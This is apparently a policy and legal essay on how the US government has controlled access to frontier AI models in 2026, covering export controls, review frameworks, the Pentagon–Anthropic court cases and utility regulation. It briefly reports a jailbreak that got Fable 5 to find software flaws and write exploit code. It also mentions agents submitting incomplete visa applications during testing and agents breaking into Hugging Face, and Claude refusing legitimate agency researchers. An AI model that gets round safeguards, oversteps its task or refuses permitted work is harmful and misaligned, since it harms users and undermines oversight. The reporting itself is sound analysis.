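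This reply is fairly convincing if the market has collapsed, because private labs might no longer be able to offer much more. It is weaker when applied to Ackerman's plan to seize successful companies, because their researchers could get high salaries abroad or from any developer the government hadn't taken. A partial stake reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under Senator Sanders's bill, a company that gave shares to employees would have to issue matching new shares to the fund, so paying staff in shares would cost more.

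### The state as owner, customer and regulator

The US government already regulates AI developers and buys from them. If it also owned shares in them, a decision to delay a model could reduce the value of its own investment. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Nvidia would be an obvious case, because the government decides which chips the company may sell to China. Officials might also favour developers the government partly owned when awarding contracts or choosing trusted partners.

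Sanders and Schneier think the companies would influence the government more than it would influence them. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, but this doesn't seem to have made those companies greener, and Sanders and Schneier think dependence on oil money has held back Norway's climate policy. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, expects companies to use the government's place on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, fears political pressure on the models' answers.

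Senator Sanders would respond by putting the shares under commissioners who cannot own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for serious failings. His bill also lets directors put public safety above profit, which partly answers the comparison with Norway. But the fund would also pay for annual cheques to the public, and voters used to receiving $1,000 a year might resent a commissioner who blocked a profitable release.

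Kalash's passive fund would reduce the conflict more reliably, because officials couldn't use its shares to direct the company. But they also couldn't use the shares to help anyone the company had refused, so the government would still need a law or a contract to change who got access.

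## How the US government has used its influence over access since June 2026

The US government has changed who gets access to the strongest models without buying shares, signing a contract or passing a new law. Its actions since June 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether a government makes better decisions about access than companies do.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

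The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order places the 30 days before this restricted release, so the public could wait considerably longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

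The order includes little on who should benefit. One passage directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, whether a hospital seeking access or a developer trying to hold the government to 30 days.

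The government's two strongest interventions came in June, before the agencies had designed this review.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic launched the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

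Lutnick used export-control powers, whose reach over AI models is legally unsettled. Bloomberg found that he gave no basis for the restriction, although he cited laws on civilian technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relates that Reuters treated that risk as the reason and mentioned China and Russia. Both accounts can be right, because a general risk of military misuse doesn't explain what was wrong with Fable 5 in particular. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reason, or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

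The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the Commerce Department appears to have published no tests that contradict it.

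Officials give a different account, in which Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the rules didn't require this.

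Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that he based this on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

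The suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their research. But Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers considered the original safeguards strong, and the case for an emergency suspension looks weak.

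### The request to OpenAI

On June 26 OpenAI also announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, and limited it to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limit and that the company had told officials who was taking part. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the number of partners at around 20 and calls them "government-approved". OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it had to get approval for the partners or only tell officials who they were, which is a much weaker duty.

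OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, stayed below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical, and it didn't produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself. But OpenAI also wrote that such tests can't capture every possible misuse, and it gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, so it might have limited some users' access anyway.

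People who rarely agree criticised the restriction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the country was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's actions a "power grab". *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) also describes a letter of concern from at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics.

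OpenAI released the models generally on July 9, after 13 days.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over who chooses

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Trump's June order had called for. It gathers reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day.

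Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle would do much more. Two people familiar with the matter said that officials were dictating which organisations could use the latest models. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving users. The government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts, which left Project Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

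That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's list of approved organisations, which was only three weeks old. But CNBC relied on anonymous sources who were partly making predictions. Trump's order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users, and officials help review applicants only for the top tier of Anthropic's October programme. CNBC seems to have been right that officials wanted a say, but to have overstated how much influence they would get.

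### A finished framework that outsiders couldn't read

The agencies had finished designing the voluntary review by August 1, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go through it. The framework may not have been quite final, since *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls it a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

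Keeping the review framework secret probably hurts small developers more than large ones. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it months ahead, and may learn about a problem only when it submits a finished model. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

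The framework was still confidential in September and appears to have remained so. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", CBS News reported. His praise is mildly encouraging, but it comes from a company that had just been through the review and will need to go through it again.

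Prospective users, such as banks, knew even less, because there were no public criteria for trusted-partner status. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described the status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### Between threats and self-policing

Officials have alternated between threatening the companies and trusting them. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. A developer can still decline a voluntary review, but after that remark it would have to consider that it might face an export directive.

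By autumn the government's tone had softened. On October 1, two days after six companies signed the White House accord on safety, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an apparent change in the White House's direction since June.

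Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, then took a firmer line, saying on October 17 that Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", as reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents, such as the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reports would help officials learn about accidents, but people refused access to a model still wouldn't learn from them why someone else got it.

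### Whether this was licensing in practice

In his late June essay *What Should Be Done*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that the administration had created a licensing system while denying it. Ball, who proposed the market for private regulators, worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and has since joined OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records. He writes that the essay doesn't represent the company's views, but OpenAI had a direct interest in ending the restriction he was criticising.

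Ball mainly complains that nobody knew how to get a licence, including the officials who granted it. He predicted that, without a standard that made them comfortable, officials would answer "no" whenever a developer asked to release a model this strong to the public. He also says that delays use up the few months in which a new model earns most, and that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell worldwide. He adds that developers need many real users to find out which safeguards work.

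The prediction soon proved wrong. Fable 5 returned on July 1 and GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, weeks before the agencies finished their framework. This weakens Ball's point about delay, but officials could approve both models without a standard, which supports his point about arbitrariness.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also describes the government's steps as equivalent to a licensing regime, so the charge doesn't rest only on a writer with ties to OpenAI. The think tank worries about how a president with a history of retaliation might use such a regime. The description is almost literally true of Anthropic's case in June, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI agreed to a request. It fits the review in place since August only if developers believe that refusing would bring a directive, and Kessler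 gave them some reason to believe that.

### Five tests of the record

A fair process for deciding access should follow a published standard, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. It should also be reasonably quick and run by people who understand the models. Both the government and the companies can be held to these criteria.

| Test | Government in June | Government review since August | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes |
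|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | Classified threshold, confidential framework | Published levels of access; detailed requirements from Anthropic since October |
| Stated reasons | A general risk of foreign misuse for Anthropic's models; little for GPT-5.6 | No duty to publish any | Full explanations of some general decisions, but no promise of reasons for a refusal |
| Appeal | Anthropic could negotiate or apply for a licence; users could do neither | No enforceable rights under the order | Reapplication to the same company |
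| Speed | 18 days for Fable 5, 13 for GPT-5.6 | Up to 30 days before restricted release | A two-day target for simple applications; months for ENISA |
| Expertise | Disputed | Strong at the NSA, weakened in civilian agencies | Strong, with a commercial interest |

The companies do better than the government on published standards, although Anthropic's detailed requirements are only two months old. Both the companies and the government do badly on appeals. Anthropic could at least negotiate with a cabinet secretary, which a small developer might struggle to do. A customer missing from Lutnick's list could only hope that Anthropic or the department would add it.

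Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks before it released Fable 5, three and a half times as long as the June suspension lasted. The two delays are hard to compare, though, because Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards and its customers didn't yet rely on the model, while the suspension interrupted people's work without notice. The government suspended access quickly but took longer to explain the conditions for restoring it.

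The government's expertise varies greatly between agencies. The NSA knows a lot about hacking. The order doesn't name CAISI and only requires the agencies to consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ball writes that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. He adds that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis and couldn't talk to other agencies. The centre was active again by mid-June, when its new leader, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Kessler said the department assesses models at CAISI, so the disruption there that spring affects how far readers can trust the assessment behind the June letter.

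CISA is in worse shape. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, while the departments with most of the technical knowledge only advise. Meanwhile, Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. More inspectors may help the bureau catch smugglers but won't help it assess jailbreaks.

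In November the administration replaced Cairncross, who had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, while Davies had run cybersecurity at large companies including Unilever, so the office may now be better equipped.

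Companies' expertise also has limits. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak after Anthropic and its testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. Security workers told CyberScoop that safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 hinder legitimate defensive work but don't really prevent it.

### What can be said for the government

The danger was real. Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated attack on a company network, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball accepts that the administration was right to act on catastrophic risks, and blames advisers who had spent the previous year playing them down. An official who hears that someone has bypassed the safeguards on such a model can't know at first how serious the problem is, and waiting a week for a full analysis could be the wrong choice.

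Congress had also given officials no procedure for such a case. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and asked for a transparent process set out in law. Without one, Lutnick used the power he had, and he later reversed the decision. In Fortune (2026), a Commerce Department spokesman presented the two weeks of talks before the partial return as diligent work to protect security and America's lead in AI.

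This defence justifies a brief emergency pause better than it justifies the secrecy. Lutnick didn't need a new law to tell Anthropic what was wrong with Fable 5, or to publish a short explanation once the emergency had passed. The administration could also have asked Congress to create a procedure, but Kessler told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The reversal was also incomplete, because Anthropic's promises about future models remain in force even though the controls are gone.

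Events over these six months show that the US government can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours, that the largest developers will comply even when they disagree, and that officials can back down within weeks. It is unknown whether the suspension prevented an attack, because nobody knows who would have used the jailbreak or for what. The five tests can't settle whether the suspension was right, because they measure how officials decided, and a badly explained decision can still be correct.

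The evidence also comes from one administration and two main interventions, both within the same month. A regulator working under a statute might publish its criteria and give reasons, or it might be slower and no better informed. There may also have been more than two interventions. The public learned of the June directive because Anthropic announced it, and if another developer had received a similar letter and complied quietly, it would not appear in the public record.

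## What US law allows the government to do

Whether the June directive was lawful is a separate question from whether it was wise, and depends on the kind of order it was. The government might order a developer to withhold a model from someone, supply it to someone, hand over the model itself, or surrender the whole company. Existing law gives officials fairly strong powers to keep technology from foreigners, but hardly any to take over a developer.

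### Withholding a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a listed technology abroad. It can also write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product, without publishing a rule first. In April 2025 it used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic worked in much the same way.

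If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident doesn't.

The idea of a deemed export fits Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the June directive also covered, better than its foreign customers, because an engineer who can open the weights file may well receive controlled technology, while a customer of a hosted model never receives the weights. In 2009 guidance, the Commerce Department treated computing power supplied over the internet as a service outside the usual export rules. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but it didn't cover ordinary use of a hosted model, and the Trump administration dropped it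 that May.

The Commerce Department has a separate power to restrict help, including services, that Americans give to foreign military intelligence. That power might cover a hosted model, but it would be a strange basis for cutting off every foreigner, including people with no link to military intelligence. Whether hosted use counts as an export is unsettled. Open-weight models are mostly exempt from export controls because the rules generally exclude technology that anyone can download.

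A company has few ways to challenge an export decision. The 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to contest agency actions. A developer could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers under the act. No court appears to have ruled on the June directive before the government lifted it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act exempts most "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are information too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't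 authorise tariffs, so the justices may be wary of other new uses.

Neither law gives officials a general power to keep a model from Americans, who lost access in June only as a side effect.

### Supplying a model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to imposing a duty to supply. The president can require a company to accept an order and put it ahead of other business. The order must serve national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to keep natural gas flowing to a nearly bankrupt Californian utility whose suppliers wanted to stop deliveries. A president might therefore be able to use it to give a power company, as well as the army, access to a restricted model.

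Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a developer can normally reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants a product the developer doesn't supply. The government could probably insist on priority, on the usual terms, for a model that the developer already sells. It would have more trouble demanding the same model without restrictions on its use, because the developer could argue that those restrictions are part of its regular terms.

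An order to retrain a model would be even harder to defend. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, even ventilators or masks. The writer, a former technical employee of a frontier lab who claims no legal expertise, adds that officials couldn't specify the result of a training run precisely enough to order it.

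Courts have mostly dealt with the Defense Production Act in disputes over late deliveries. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the act could excuse McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the manufacturer had put military orders first. The ruling helps companies that obey the government, but it doesn't settle what the government can order an AI developer to do.

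The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress renews most of the act for only a few years at a time, so these powers can lapse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, then punished the company under other laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

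American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, whose terms already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn, it told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

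Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It believed Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't anticipated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. As an example, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic had been willing to consider exceptions to one of its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Someone fighting a war could reasonably object to that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful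 military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. This argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

On February 24 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

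Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and he signed formal designations on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The designations threatened much more of Anthropic's business than its Pentagon contract. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

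### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive military system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Lawfare explained that an excluded company can challenge a decision under the 2018 act by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in California.

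The first rulings went in opposite directions. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. She observed that, under Hegseth's announcement, a company with a customer service chatbot based on Claude couldn't be a defence contractor, according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's need to secure AI "during an active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

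Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, while Anthropic had openly disagreed about the terms of a contract. The Pentagon justified the designation only with a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government's lawyers stopped relying on that argument.

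The judge also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Hegseth hadn't explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the man negotiating the contract had assessed the risk, a job the regulations give to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

On the constitutional questions, she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process. Michael's memo supports the first finding, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts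 with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that its reason for doing so doesn't matter. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The court also had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin had seen the trouble there as a technical problem that Anthropic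 worked promptly to fix.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because the statutes are worded differently and only section 3252 refers to an adversary. Their constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority saw no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, which it attributed to the contract dispute. The majority also considered it sufficient for Anthropic to have a chance to respond afterwards, given the government's need to act quickly.

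The majority reads "manipulate" too broadly. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so every developer "manipulates" them in this sense. The National Law Review adds that the government could designate an ordinary software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected on similar grounds in her dissent, and would have limited the word to deliberate subversion or deception, like the sabotage listed beside it.

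On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before anyone produced the reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

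Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors.

A designation can penalise a developer for refusing to supply a model, but can't compel it to do so. If the developer still refuses, the government loses access to the model. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos even though one designation was still in force.

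### Handing over the model

The government already runs copies of some models under contract. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov and has no technical way to enforce its usage terms. If the Pentagon broke those terms, the company could presumably sue, but it couldn't switch the model off. Refusals that Anthropic had trained into the weights would still remain, so having a copy wouldn't let the Pentagon use the model for everything.

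No existing law clearly allows officials to demand the weights of any frontier model they choose. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand records and carry out inspections, and a government lawyer might argue that weights are records. But officials may use that power only to carry out the act, and weights, which let their holder run the whole product, are very different from a report on a training run. Courts don't seem to have tested the argument. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a direct power to demand weights, which suggests that its sponsors thought a new law was needed.

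A demand for weights might also require payment. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets, which weights almost certainly are. It also held that a company can lose the protection if it submits a secret in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing how the government may use it. Congress might therefore avoid paying by requiring developers to hand over the weights as a condition of releasing a model. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the court refused to treat ordinary sales as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A developer would argue that selling access to a model is also an ordinary sale, unlike selling a pesticide.

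### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment protects Amodei's public statements whether or not it also protects Claude's answers, so Judge Lin didn't have to decide whether a model is speech. An order to withhold or retrain a model might force a court to decide that question.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits a model's weights poorly, since they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read. A model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

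A developer's best argument may be that its choices about how a model behaves are a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. Anthropic could argue that it does the same when it trains Claude to refuse a request, and that an order to remove the refusal would compel it to speak. The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does, such as writing code that breaks into a bank, rather than the expression of an opinion.

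A court could accept both arguments in different cases. A narrow restriction on hacking tools would probably survive, because laws that affect speech can stand when the government has a strong enough reason. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because of the data the app collected. An order to change a model's political answers would be much harder to defend.

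### Surrendering the company

In his February post, Trump threatened Anthropic with "the Full Power of the Presidency" if it didn't help the government phase out its products. The main precedent on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to seize them.

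Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the court's main one. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and a court would normally stop the action only if the whole federal government lacked the power to take it.
2. **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
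3. **Congress has opposed the action.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress can't restrict.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such disputes and Truman hadn't used them. A president who seized an AI developer today would probably face the same difficulty. Ackerman's plan to use the Defense Production Act against the developers relies on the act's original power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials" and Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so it may not apply to an AI developer.

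*Youngstown* protects a company more strongly when the government seizes its property than when the government stops buying from it. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge Trump's order to federal agencies, and this was the only major claim it lost in California. Judge Lin found that the company's brief references to procurement law didn't show that the president had clearly exceeded his authority.

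Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the government would have to pay just compensation. This usually means the market price, or about $2.5 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The government would also have to pay for a temporary takeover. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a laundry taken over by the army during the Second World War was owed compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of its building.

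Congress has broad power to tax, but the companies would surely argue that Senator Sanders's tax, payable only in shares, amounts to a taking of private property.

### What Congress would have to enact

Each kind of order would need a different statute.

| Order | What Congress would need to provide |
|---|---|
| Withhold a model | Authority to delay or limit a release inside the United States, and a clear rule on whether foreigners' use of a hosted model is an export |
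| Supply a model | A definition of who is entitled to access, at what price and on what terms, with grounds for refusal and somewhere to appeal |
| Hand over the weights | Authority to demand a copy, limits on what officials may do with it, security rules, and payment where the Constitution requires it |
| Surrender the company | Authority to acquire it, the money to pay for it, a way to value it, and a body to run it |

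The first statute would be easiest to defend if it covered only dangerous abilities and let a court review each decision. Congress could base a duty to supply on common-carrier law, which requires some businesses to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Congress would also have to say how the duty applies to a model too dangerous for general release, because having to serve everyone would defeat the purpose of restricting it.

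To prevent a repeat of the Pentagon dispute, Congress could make a smaller change and limit section 4713 to hostile or deceptive conduct, as Judge Henderson would have done. The Pentagon could then still stop buying from a developer whose terms it disliked, but it couldn't use that section to bar the developer from other companies' defence contracts just because the developer's models refuse some requests.

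## What utility regulation offers and where the comparison fails

Congress would have precedent for requiring developers to supply their models. For centuries, English and American law has made some businesses serve the public while leaving them in private hands. Ferry operators and railways with this obligation, known as common carriers, must carry anyone who pays a reasonable fare and can't favour one customer over another without good reason. Telephone companies later came under similar rules and stayed private, apart from a year of government control during the First World War.

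### Why some private businesses had to serve the public

Lawmakers and judges have mainly relied on three reasons for regulating a business as a utility. Some businesses are natural monopolies, meaning one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. A second set of water pipes under the same street would cost a lot without bringing anyone more water. Other businesses sell something people can't do without, such as heating in winter. And some control a bottleneck, a point that other people's trade has to pass through.

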